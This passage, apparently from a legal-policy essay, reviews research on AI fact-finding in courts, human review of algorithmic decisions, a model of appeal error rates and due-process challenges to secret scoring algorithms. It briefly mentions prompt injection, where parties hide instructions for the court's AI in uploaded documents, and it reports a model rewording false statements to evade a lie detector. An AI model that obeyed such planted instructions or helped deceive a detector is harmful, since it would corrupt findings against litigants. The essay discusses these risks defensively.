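The argument that the law owes people accuracy, and not a human, depends on the error rates of the machine and the judge. The tile examples used invented rates of 8% and 12% because no research has yet measured real ones for disputes of that kind. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) treats reliability as specific to the tool, the task and the data, and concludes that a lawyer can't judge from a handful of academic studies how far to trust a tool in her case. The existing studies are more useful for finding specific faults, and a few compare models with people on the same task.

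### Measuring accuracy without an answer key

Most contested facts, such as how much adhesive a contractor put under the tiles, have no verified answer to check an AI's finding against. Researchers therefore tend to measure how often the AI agrees with whoever decided the case.

Agreement with human judges is a poor measure of a machine's accuracy when the judges also make mistakes. Suppose judges decide 88% of tile disputes correctly and a machine agrees with them in 90%. If all the disagreements are in cases the judges got wrong, the machine is right in 98% of cases. If they are all in cases the judges got right, it is right in only 78%. A perfect machine would have a lower agreement rate than this one, at 88%.

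Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave five models with web search 259 real disputes from Polymarket, a site where people bet on public events. When users contest a result there, holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on what happened. The best three models matched the vote 88–90% of the time. But the vote itself can be doubtful. In a market worth more than $200 million, voters decided that Volodymyr Zelensky had not worn a suit, though many bettors thought he had. The researchers also seem to have relied on instructions to keep the models from searching for anything published after the vote, so some models may have found the result.

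Some studies use the average human answer instead. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model chose sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. This is good evidence of consistency but weaker evidence of accuracy, because if most judges are too harsh on some defendants, the average is too harsh as well. The study also tested sentencing rather than findings about what happened.

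Reversal rates have the problems that came up in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, and deferential review also keeps them low however many findings are wrong.

Staged cases measure accuracy directly, because the organisers know the truth, but they are hard to make realistic. A volunteer who lies in an experiment has much less to lose than a contractor facing a $4,000 order, and the answer to a well-known factual question may be in a model's training data.

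Researchers can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the documents, and see whether the finding changes. They don't need to know the correct finding, because two opposite findings on the same evidence can't both be right. If reordering the documents reverses 20% of findings, the average error rate across the two versions must be at least 10%. Consistent findings don't show that a system is accurate, because it could make the same errors in both versions.

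### How well people find facts

In *The American Jury* (1966), the classic study of human fact-finding, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided more than 3,500 criminal cases that went to juries. The judges agreed with the jury in roughly three-quarters of them. If every verdict were simply right or wrong, either the judge or the jury would have been wrong in each of the other cases, and their average error rate would be at least one in eight. But not every verdict is simply right or wrong. A jury may acquit someone it thinks is probably guilty, because the law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt or because it feels sorry for him.

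According to research summarised in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), ordinary people do no better than chance at telling when someone is lying, and professional experience, such as being a police officer, doesn't help much. People also tend to believe what they hear. Structured methods, such as interview techniques that make strategic use of evidence, can raise accuracy to around 70%.

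These results weaken one of the usual reasons for deferring to trial judges, which is that they saw the witness. Hearings can still be useful, because a judge can ask the customer when the dishwasher leaked and compare her answer with her text messages without having to judge whether she looks honest.

Courts also make mistakes when they decide cases on paper, even when nobody contests the claim. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in Los Angeles in which the court had granted a default judgment, meaning that the creditor won because the debtor didn't respond. In 4% of the cases, the defects were serious enough that the court should have refused judgment. In 10%, inconsistencies should have reduced the amount owed, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment. Many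 of these errors may have been technical, but a debtor still loses money if the judgment is for more than they owe.

### "Judge AI" and questions of law

The best-known comparison of a language model with judges is Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025). *Judge AI* gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had considered in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case file varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent had little effect on them. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, as law students had in the earlier experiment. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

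A later experiment tested a newer model on which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. The AI made no factual or legal errors, whereas judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made such errors, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), a report of a lecture by Posner. Posner did not conclude that AI should replace judges. He thinks good judging sometimes requires more than applying the rule.

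Both experiments supplied the facts and tested mainly what the decision-maker did with them. They suggest that a machine can read a written account carefully and apply a rule to it, which would help in a case about a missed deadline. They don't show whether it can work out which of two accounts is true.

An older test, reported in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), had nearly the opposite result to Posner's. Models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. Those models are now out of date, but the contrast is a good reason not to assume that success on one legal task carries over to another.

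### Weighing conflicting evidence

*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) tested models on work closer to that of a small claims court. The models were given the claims and each side's list of evidence from 657 Chinese civil cases about matters such as rent, wages and faulty sales. They had to infer the facts and predict whether the court had upheld each claim fully, partly or not at all. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched the court on 53% of claims, compared with about a third for random guessing. Giving it the court's own findings of fact raised this only to 56%, so most of its errors came from predicting what the court would do with the facts.

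These scores are out of date, but one pattern is worth checking in current models. When the claimant had won everything, GPT-4o decided 88% of the claims correctly if the defendant had submitted no evidence, but only 31% if the defendant had submitted some. When the claimant had lost everything and the defendant had submitted nothing, it decided about 30% correctly. GPT-4o seems to have treated the existence of defence evidence as a clue to who won. An online court that used such a model would often rule wrongly against defendants who submitted nothing because the claim was too weak to need an answer.

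Newer models can also be too ready to pick a side. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested four recent models on 150 factual claims for which a fact-checking dataset recorded conflicting evidence. The models' instructions described "conflicting" as a possible answer in detail and gave three examples, but the models still declared the claim true or false in 21–48% of cases. In a related test, a panel of models rejected the claim that face masks cause hypoxia (a lack of oxygen) with 96% average confidence, even though the evidence included a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods.

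A court has to pick a side even when the evidence conflicts, and conflicting evidence may still favour one party, so a machine that picks a side isn't necessarily wrong. But the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. A machine that doesn't recognise this balance may find for the customer when a careful judge would remain in doubt and find for the contractor. If the machine is also 96% confident, a system that refers only uncertain cases to a judge won't refer this one. Xu acknowledges that nobody has independently checked the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so the exact rates may be off.

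The models sometimes pick a side even when they can identify the conflict in the evidence. When Xu asked two of them separately whether the evidence was two-sided, they identified the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had picked a side. A court could therefore ask the machine to assess the balance of evidence separately, before asking for a finding.

Adding opposing advocates does not seem to solve the problem. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a simulated tribunal in which one model argued for a claim, another challenged it, and an auditor decided which findings to admit. Of the 300 claims sampled, 45 had conflicting evidence, but only two of the 958 verdicts the tribunal issued across the whole study were "conflicting". The tribunal could also decline to give a verdict, which is useful if a judge then takes the case.

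Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, had models play the judge and both parties in 100 Chinese civil cases, then compared the results with the real judgments. Simulating a hearing improved the overall score by 2% to 7% compared with giving the model the facts and asking for a judgment. In every version of the experiment, the models did worst at getting the amount of money right. These scores need some caution because a model assigned them, and in one version it was the same model that had played the judge.

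### Models as jurors and lie detectors

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) had 20 models act as jurors in 500 invented American criminal cases. Each model played 12 jurors with different backgrounds and political views, and decided each case with and without a statement from the defendant. Adding the statement changed between 14% and 32% of verdicts, depending on the model. Fifteen of the 20 models gave harsher verdicts on average with the statement, even though the statements were meant to win sympathy or justify what the defendant had done.

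The changes often went in both directions. GPT-5.5 gave a more lenient verdict 8.8% of the time and a harsher one 9.0% of the time. The statements may have helped some defendants and hurt others, but some of the changes could be random variation between runs. The invented cases were meant to be controversial and have no correct verdict, so the study can't show that either verdict was wrong.

The AI jurors' politics strongly affected how severe they were, and they were generally more lenient towards defendants with backgrounds like their own. Human jurors may do the same, but a court using AI doesn't need to give it a political identity. Because the court's instructions to the AI can affect its verdict, the parties should be able to see them.

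Software is not a dependable lie detector either. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) notes that language-analysis programs sometimes do better than people, but rarely by enough to persuade researchers to give up on human judgment. It also describes a study of recorded interviews in which a language model's performance depended on the topic. A system that detects lies about cheating in an experiment might therefore fail to detect lies about a leaking dishwasher.

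### Order, wording and the quality of the writing

Evidence can have more influence when it comes last. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six simplified Polish criminal cases. It compared GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, each in 720 experimental trials, with earlier results from judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people without legal training. The humans and both models rated guilt higher when the incriminating evidence came after the exonerating evidence.

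The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o or the humans. Better instructions did not reliably reduce it, and telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased it by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. A court could more simply run the file in several orders and send the case to a judge if the finding changes. It could not test a human judge this way, because the judge would remember the case from the first hearing.

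*Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question could lead models to interpret the same legal text very differently. Models also differ from one another on when to break a contract, which is why Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, calls the choice of model "an exercise of legal judgment".

Irrelevant personal details may also influence a finding. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of how models handle court work in South Korea, includes pairs of documents that differ only in details such as gender, nationality or social status. It cites a study of 16 models that found widespread inconsistency and bias when such details changed. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported that language models were more likely to convict hypothetical defendants who used African American English than those who used standard English. Those models are old, and someone should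 repeat the test with current ones on civil disputes, where many people will write their own statements.

A party may also win because of better arguments. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had four models write arguments for both sides of 15 appeals that had divided human judges, and had 20 model set-ups decide between them. If the advocate's quality made no difference, each would have won half the time. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, and when the best faced the worst, some model judges sided with the best more than 90% of the time. The larger models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the harder to sway, siding with the stronger advocate about 60–63% of the time.

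These were hard legal questions without an agreed answer, and a judge ought to be open to a good argument, so the results don't count as errors. Human judges presumably also favour better advocates. Suttle and Lillis add that a model can look impartial because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. The results are more worrying for questions of fact, because how well a party writes about a tiling job has no bearing on how much adhesive is under the tiles.

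People can also use AI to mislead a machine. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and a language model reworded false statements to get them past an automated lie detector. The people succeeded about half the time and the model about 91% of the time. The detector was a text classifier, not a general-purpose AI, so other systems may be harder to fool. But an honest contractor might also ask a chatbot to tidy up his statement, which would make its wording an even less useful clue to whether it is true. A party could also try to hide instructions for the machine in an uploaded document. The court would have to design the system to treat everything the parties upload as evidence rather than as instructions, and test whether it does.

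### Missing and invented facts

An AI can read a file and leave out the fact that decides the case. *TriBench-Ko* tested 13 models on 1,414 true-or-false questions based on real Korean judgments, covering tasks such as summarising decisions and linking evidence to claims. Three lawyers checked the answers. A leading problem was that models often failed to notice when a statement left out something legally important.

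Poor summaries also affect later steps. Chen and colleagues simulated trials in which a model summarised each stage. When they replaced only that model with a much weaker one, the overall quality of the judgments fell by about 9%, with some of the largest losses in assigning liability and calculating amounts.

Invention gets more attention than omission, partly because made-up precedents have embarrassed lawyers and tribunals. *TriBench-Ko* cites a 2024 study in which models invented answers to 58–88% of questions about American federal cases. Those models answered from memory, so the rates are a poor guide to what a current model would do when given the case file. A court can catch many inventions by requiring the machine to cite a document for every fact it finds. Citations don't reveal omissions, because a finding can cite ten photographs correctly and still ignore the text message about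 the dishwasher. The parties could catch that omission by checking the machine's summary before it decides, as the AI Arbitrator lets them do.

### Which disputes suit a machine

The evidence is most encouraging for disputes that depend on what documents contain. AI could check whether a payment arrived, whether someone gave notice within 90 days, or whether the invoices add up to the amount claimed. Worledge and colleagues found that AI help cut people's errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34% when a legal requirement meant searching through many documents. People still made the decisions, but the results suggest that software is good at the kind of searching that court staff do badly when tired.

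Even establishing sums and dates can take judgment. Adding up unpaid rent is arithmetic, but deciding how much a badly laid floor is worth is harder, and Chen and colleagues' models got amounts wrong more often than anything else. In one of the Chinese rent cases, the tenant's notice gave 31 May as the moving-out date, but the court found that the tenant was still there in July. An AI fact-finder would have to decide whether to believe the notice, not just read it accurately.

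Disputes that depend on whom to believe are not yet suitable for a machine to decide alone. People are bad at detecting lies too, but a judge can ask questions and look for more evidence. A machine could do some of this if the court let it, but the studies here mostly tested machines that could only use the evidence they were given. The tile dispute depends only partly on whom to believe. A machine may be able to decide it from clear photographs of bare adhesive, but not from conflicting accounts of a phone call.

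### A trial that would settle the question

A court could measure an actual error rate by running Volokh's test for findings of fact on real disputes over tiles. In each dispute, an inspector would lift several tiles and seal the results. The machine and one judge would each decide the case from the same case file, and a second judge would decide it after a short hearing. None of them would see the inspector's results or one another's findings.

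A human hearing combines a human decision-maker with a chance to ask questions, and using two judges helps separate the effects of each. If the judge who holds a hearing does much better than the judge who only reads the file, the improvement probably comes from the questions. The court could then test whether a machine that asks questions does equally well.

If the true error rates were 8% for the machine and 12% for judges, the trial would need roughly 800 disputes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $200 per inspection, that would cost $160,000 plus the judges' time, which is not much for a court system that intends to let a machine decide thousands of cases a year. Comparing error rates within smaller groups would require more cases. In a group of 50 slate floors, a doubled error rate would mean about eight mistakes instead of four, which could easily be chance.

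The court should also run altered copies of each file through the machine. Some would reorder the documents or reword a party's statement in rougher or more polished English, without changing the facts. Others would come from people paid to mislead the machine. The court should record which side each mistake favoured, because an overall error rate of 8% could hide the fact that nearly all the mistakes favour the customer.

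This trial would not cover disputed phone calls, since lifting a tile doesn't reveal what anyone said. For those, the court would need cases where a recording exists and the organisers can withhold it. People who agree to take part may also be more honest than the average litigant. A supplier can replace a model within months, so the court would have to keep some sealed cases in reserve to test each new version before using it.

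## Whether human review corrects machine errors

An appeal to a human makes findings more accurate only if reviewers fix more mistakes than they introduce. A reviewer who upholds every finding does neither, while one who decides by coin toss corrects half the wrong findings and overturns half the correct ones.

Most of the evidence about judges concerns risk scores, because American judges have worked alongside them for years and often disagree with them.

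### Judges who override risk scores

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Judges received an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant before trial, and were free to reject it. They did so in 18% of all cases, and in more than half of those where the algorithm recommended detention. Their only legal aim was to release most defendants while limiting how many missed court or were arrested again.

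Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Because the court's rota assigned judges more or less at random, the researchers could use lenient judges' results to estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't look worse merely for releasing more people.

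On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10%, who did better than the algorithm, had about as much experience as their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

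The better judges seem to have made good use of information that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. These results suggest that not every judge will improve on a machine, and that a human helps most when they know something relevant that the machine doesn't. An appeal can give them that information.

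*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 cases from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a risk score and a recommendation. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation about 70% of the time when the judge had not seen it and 76% when the judge had, but seeing it did not make the decisions more accurate. When the judge overrode the recommendation, the override was not reliably correct. But following the recommendation every time would have been worse, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved without it. These results are interim, as the trial was still collecting data.

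The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Dane County recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, and unnecessary harshness counted as an error in the trial. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which removed differences in harshness. A judge can therefore be worse than an algorithm at telling which defendants are risky but still make fewer errors if the algorithm is too strict.

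An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found that the score had little overall effect on the judge. However, the score may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky, and these changes could largely cancel out in the average.

Judges may also reject a recommendation because they have a different goal. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for nonviolent offenders, hoping to keep low-risk ones out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off. Those who barely qualified as low-risk were 6 percentage points less likely to be behind bars, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the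 tool recommended for diversion. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants because courts have long considered young people less to blame, even though they are among the most likely to reoffend. Adopting the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. If reoffending were the only measure, this leniency would count as error. Such a conflict is less likely in the tile dispute, where the machine and the reviewer have the same task of establishing how much adhesive the contractor used.

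### Agreeing too easily

The bail judges disagreed with the algorithm too readily. The concern about judges who sign AI drafts is the opposite problem, automation bias, in which people defer to a machine too readily. People don't always defer, however. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes an experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. But they had made their own predictions before they saw the advice, and a referee who opens a finished draft may not have formed a view of the case.

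Vos warned in Sydney that economic and time pressure will inevitably lead a judge presented with 1,000 machine decisions to approve them. Spending ten minutes on each would take 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. "Inevitably" may be too strong, but courts already behave this way without AI. Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes checking each request for a default judgment in a debt case against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 such requests, all of which the court had granted, and found that six had defects serious enough for the court to refuse them.

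Disagreeing with a machine can also take more work than agreeing with it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that recommends whether to grant someone benefits. The caseworker makes the final decision, but has to justify any departure from the recommendation in a report, and quality assurance staff check the justification. Caseworkers may also think Avola simply applies the law, and so see little reason to doubt it. An office that wanted caseworkers to check recommendations properly could also ask for reasons in a random sample of the cases where they accept them.

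Fear of blame may influence human reviewers as much as workload does. The economist Alex Albright studied bail in Kentucky, where judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%, perhaps because a judge who follows a recommendation is less exposed if the defendant reoffends. Public scrutiny can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Missed court dates and new arrests changed little, so agreeing with the algorithm more often did not make the judges' decisions noticeably better.

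The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* relied on written warnings to prevent this sort of deference. Warnings may do some good. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 93% of people who had been told that an AI could make mistakes later reported noticing some, compared with 82% of people who hadn't been told. But the people who accepted the AI's biased advice most readily also tended to find it the most helpful. A court therefore shouldn't treat judges' satisfaction with a tool as evidence that they are checking it.

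Adding a human often helps less than hoped, because people both override good advice and accept bad advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A combination can fail this test and still do better than an unaided person. The experiments covered many kinds of task, and because they ended in mid-2023, few can have involved anything like a current language model.

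Combinations of people and AI did best where people were better than the AI, according to MIT Sloan, where the three researchers work. Michigan's unemployment fraud system may be an example. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* reports that about 85% of the system's fraud findings were false when it worked alone (Pasquale cites 93%), compared with about 44% when officials were involved. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a terrible error rate, but the officials probably did improve on a system this inaccurate. Vaccaro and colleagues' results give less reason to expect improvement when people check a machine that is better than they are.

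Governments often permit a doubtful algorithm on condition that a human oversees it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the legal scholar Ben Green argues that people often can't provide this oversight, and that requiring it then makes the algorithm look safer than it is. His examples include *Loomis* and Indiana's *Malenchik*, where the courts accepted risk scores on the basis that judges would use their discretion. Green would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it. Nevada could have done this for its unemployment appeals by putting known mistakes into test drafts and counting how many the referees caught.

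### Checking a language model's work

The best evidence on legal work by a language model is more encouraging. Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students each review 12 real debt cases from Los Angeles, with up to ten minutes per case. Some students, chosen at random, saw a language model's recommendation on each legal requirement, with quotations from the file. They were correct about 5 percentage points more often than the others and worked about a quarter faster.

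The students also caught most of the model's mistakes, though they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation where students working alone had got the answer right. On six of the seven requirements, the students and the model together were slightly more accurate than the model alone. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is better than the usual one in Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments. The quotations probably helped, because a student can check a payment date against a quoted line in seconds but would take much longer to find it in a 55-page file.

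The model's help was less useful when a requirement took more reasoning. To show that it owns a debt, a company has to prove each sale in a chain of earlier owners. Six of the reviews involved a broken chain, and students caught three of them whether or not they had that help. Six reviews are too few to prove much, but the result may be relevant to the tile dispute, where a draft finding would also have to combine several pieces of evidence.

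Time and a checklist may matter as much as the technology. Without AI, the students rejected 8 of the 11 requests with the most serious defects, while the court had rejected none of the six in its own sample. But careful reviewers can also replace many correct decisions with wrong ones. The students wrongly found serious defects in 18% of the requests that had none when they worked without AI, and in 9% when they had the model's help.

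People may also wrongly feel that they have checked something thoroughly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Participants who saw a detailed log of those steps missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned display made people more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. A judge's assurance that they read a draft carefully is therefore weak evidence that the draft is correct.

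The largest experiment with real judges tested the effects of giving them an AI assistant, not whether they corrected machine errors. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive an AI assistant called JudgeGPT with training in how to use it, JudgeGPT with only general training, or general training alone. Districts where a typical share of judges had JudgeGPT and the specific training resolved about 6.3% more cases a year, and the rate of appeals fell slightly.

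The experiment is good evidence that AI can help a court work faster, but much weaker evidence that judges notice when it is wrong. Fewer appeals could mean that the judges made fewer mistakes, but a better-written ruling may also persuade a loser to give up. The researchers did not test whether judges caught the assistant's errors, and most judges weren't using it to draft findings. According to The Decoder, only about a fifth of requests asked it to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning.

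### Why an appeal is a different task

Almost all of these studies tested approval, in which a person checks each output as it arrives and nobody tells them where the mistake might be. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges usually decided from the report before the hearing. The hearing generally lasted less than five minutes, the prosecutor almost never attended, and the public defender had little to add. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over a debt respond, so court staff have to find any defects themselves.

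An appeal starts with someone who thinks the finding is wrong and has a reason to prove it. The contractor knows how he laid the floor and has $4,000 at stake. He can direct the reviewer to the photograph that the machine misread, or produce a recording of the phone call about the dishwasher. The reviewer can then check a specific claim instead of searching the whole file for an error that may not be there.

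A reviewer who hears only appeals should also see a higher share of wrong findings than one who checks every finding, provided that people who wrongly lost are more likely to appeal than people who deserved to lose. If a machine is right 92% of the time, someone who approves every finding unread is also right 92% of the time, so a reviewer who checks them all may conclude after some weeks that checking is pointless.

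A persuasive appellant can talk a reviewer out of a sound finding, though hearing the other party's reply reduces that risk. An appeal that gives the reviewer ten minutes with the file and no new evidence is in effect a request to approve the machine's finding, so the research on automation bias applies to it almost unchanged.

### What appeals do to 10,000 findings

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 findings and 8% are wrong, so 800 people wrongly lose. Of these, 20% appeal, as do 3% of the 9,200 people who rightly lost, so reviewers see 160 wrong findings and 276 correct ones. If they correct 60% of the wrong findings and overturn 5% of the correct ones, they fix 96 errors and introduce about 14, which reduces the total from 800 to about 718.

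In general, the number of wrong findings left is:

*W* − *W* · *a* · *c* + *S* · *b* · *s*

*W* is the number of wrong findings and *S* the number of sound ones. The share of wronged people who appeal is *a*, and *b* is the share of other losing parties who do. Reviewers correct a share *c* of the errors they see and wrongly change a share *s* of the sound findings. The table changes one number at a time.

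| What changes | From | To | Wrong findings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | 718 |
| Wronged people who appeal | 20% | 40% | 622 |
| Other losers who appeal | 3% | 6% | 732 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 60% | 80% | 686 |
| Sound findings that reviewers spoil | 5% | 10% | 732 |
| Findings the machine gets wrong | 8% | 4% | 366 |

Halving the machine's error rate helps most, which supports Huq's preference for improving the machine. But among the things an appeal system can change, the share of wronged people who appeal matters most. Perfect reviewers would still leave 640 wrong findings, because 640 people who wrongly lost didn't appeal. Ordinary reviewers would leave 622 if twice as many wronged people appealed.

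Making appeals easier would presumably also attract more appeals from people who deserved to lose. If both appeal rates doubled, the court would hear 872 appeals instead of 436, and 636 wrong findings would remain, still fewer than perfect reviewers would leave at the original appeal rates. The additional appellants might also have weaker evidence. If reviewers corrected only 40% of the errors in the additional appeals from wronged people, 668 wrong findings would remain.

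Appeals do little good if wronged people are no more likely to appeal than anyone else. If 20% of both groups appealed, reviewers would correct 96 wrong findings but overturn 92 correct ones, reducing the number of wrong findings only from 800 to 796. Huq worries about this situation. None of these rates comes from a real court, and how many wronged people actually appeal is a separate question.

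The same reviewers would reduce errors much less if they had to approve every finding. They would correct 480 of the 800 errors but wrongly overturn 460 of the 9,200 sound findings. That would leave 780 wrong findings after 10,000 reviews, compared with 718 after 436 appeals. If they overturned 6% of the sound findings instead of 5%, 872 errors would remain, more than the 800 the machine made by itself. Appeals would do more harm than good only if reviewers overturned more than about 35% of the sound findings they saw. Reviewers can therefore be too unreliable to approve every finding but reliable enough to hear appeals.

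This calculation probably makes approval look better than it is, because it assumes that reviewers catch as many errors without an appellant's help as with it. It may also overstate how often they would wrongly change sound findings, since hurried reviewers change very little, though that also means they won't correct many errors.

### Testing real appeals

A court could test how well human appeals work by extending the trial in which inspectors lift tiles and seal the results. After the machine made its findings, losers could appeal in the ordinary way, and the court would give each appealed case to three judges separately. The first would get the original file and the machine's finding, and be asked only to approve or change that finding. The second would also get the contractor's appeal, any new evidence and the customer's reply. The third would get everything the second got except the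 machine's finding.

Comparing the first two judges would show how much an appellant adds, and comparing the second and third would show whether seeing the machine's answer makes a judge less likely to correct it. After the judges had decided, the court could open the inspector's results and count how many errors each judge had corrected and how many sound findings each had wrongly changed.

A judge might defer to any earlier finding, whoever made it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, telling some that a person had produced the score and others that an AI had. The court could test for deference in the tile trial by varying the label on the first finding in the same way, and telling the judges the truth afterwards.

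The court would need roughly 100 wrong findings for each group of judges to have an 80% chance of telling a correction rate of 60% from one of 40%. At the rates in the example, about 270 appeals would include that many. The groups could review the same cases, as long as no judge saw the same one twice. The court should also open the results for several hundred findings that nobody appealed. Otherwise it would know how well judges handle the appeals they receive, but not how many people wrongly lost and did not appeal.

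The parties shouldn't lose money because of the experiment. Once the judges had finished, the court could use the inspector's results to correct any decision that was still wrong. It would be harder to get the judges to work as they normally do, because people who know that researchers are watching tend to check more carefully. The court would have to mix the test cases into the judges' normal workload, with the usual deadlines, or it would learn little about how a judge handles 1,000 files.

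## Whether a finding can be challenged without an explanation

An appeal works best when the loser can point the reviewer to a specific mistake, and for that they usually need to know something about how the machine decided. Suppose the court in the tile dispute tells the contractor only that he owes $4,000. He could ask for four kinds of explanation:

- the inputs, meaning the photographs, messages and statements the machine used;
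- the general method, including what its makers trained it on and how often it errs on floors like this one;
- the reasons for this finding, such as why it concluded that there was too little adhesive;
- what would have changed the finding, for example whether he would have won if the machine had accepted that the dishwasher leaked.

The explanation a party needs depends on the mistake. A list of inputs is enough to reveal that one of the photographs shows somebody else's kitchen, but it won't reveal that the software learned from ceramic tiles and these are slate. The reasons for the finding might show that the software misread the date of a text message. Knowing what would have changed the finding tells the contractor which evidence to look for. Loomis had little more than the inputs to his risk score.

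Landau and colleagues want people to receive enough detail to understand how a decision was made and what they must present to contest it. They also point out that a system based on probabilities will make some errors even when it works as intended. In those cases there is no fault for an explanation to reveal, so the contractor would need better evidence about the floor.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

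The Houston school district rated its teachers partly by a statistical model that compared their students' progress on tests with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its method secret from both the district and the teachers. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it classed as ineffective based on these scores.

The teachers' union sued, and the district asked the court to reject the case without a trial. In the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith allowed the main due process claim to continue. The district had admitted that the scores could contain mistakes, that it never audited them, and that a teacher who tried to recalculate a score would fail. The union's expert had also failed to recalculate the scores, despite having far more access to the underlying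 code than a teacher would. Even when somebody found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it. Changing one teacher's data meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's score.

Texas already gave these teachers a good hearing by most standards. A teacher facing dismissal could bring a representative, question witnesses, present evidence to a hearing examiner and address the school board. Smith held that this did not make up for being unable to check the score. He relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs because a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. They could question the laboratory's director but could not retest the samples, which no longer existed. The appeal court ruled that due process required giving them the chance to run their own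 tests.

Smith did not order SAS to reveal its method. If an agency can't use a secret algorithm and also provide due process, he reasoned, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". This puts the burden on the agency, which chose the product. Agencies can avoid the problem more easily before buying, and Landau and colleagues recommend contracts that stop suppliers from using trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge.

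The teachers lost their other claims. Smith accepted that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", so the district did not have to show that the scores measured good teaching well. He used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had calculated a score correctly from the right data. A teacher who won the right to check the calculation could therefore still lose her job because the formula was poor. The district settled before a final ruling on the due process claim. It agreed to restrict its use of the scores and pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to the AFT, a national teachers' union.

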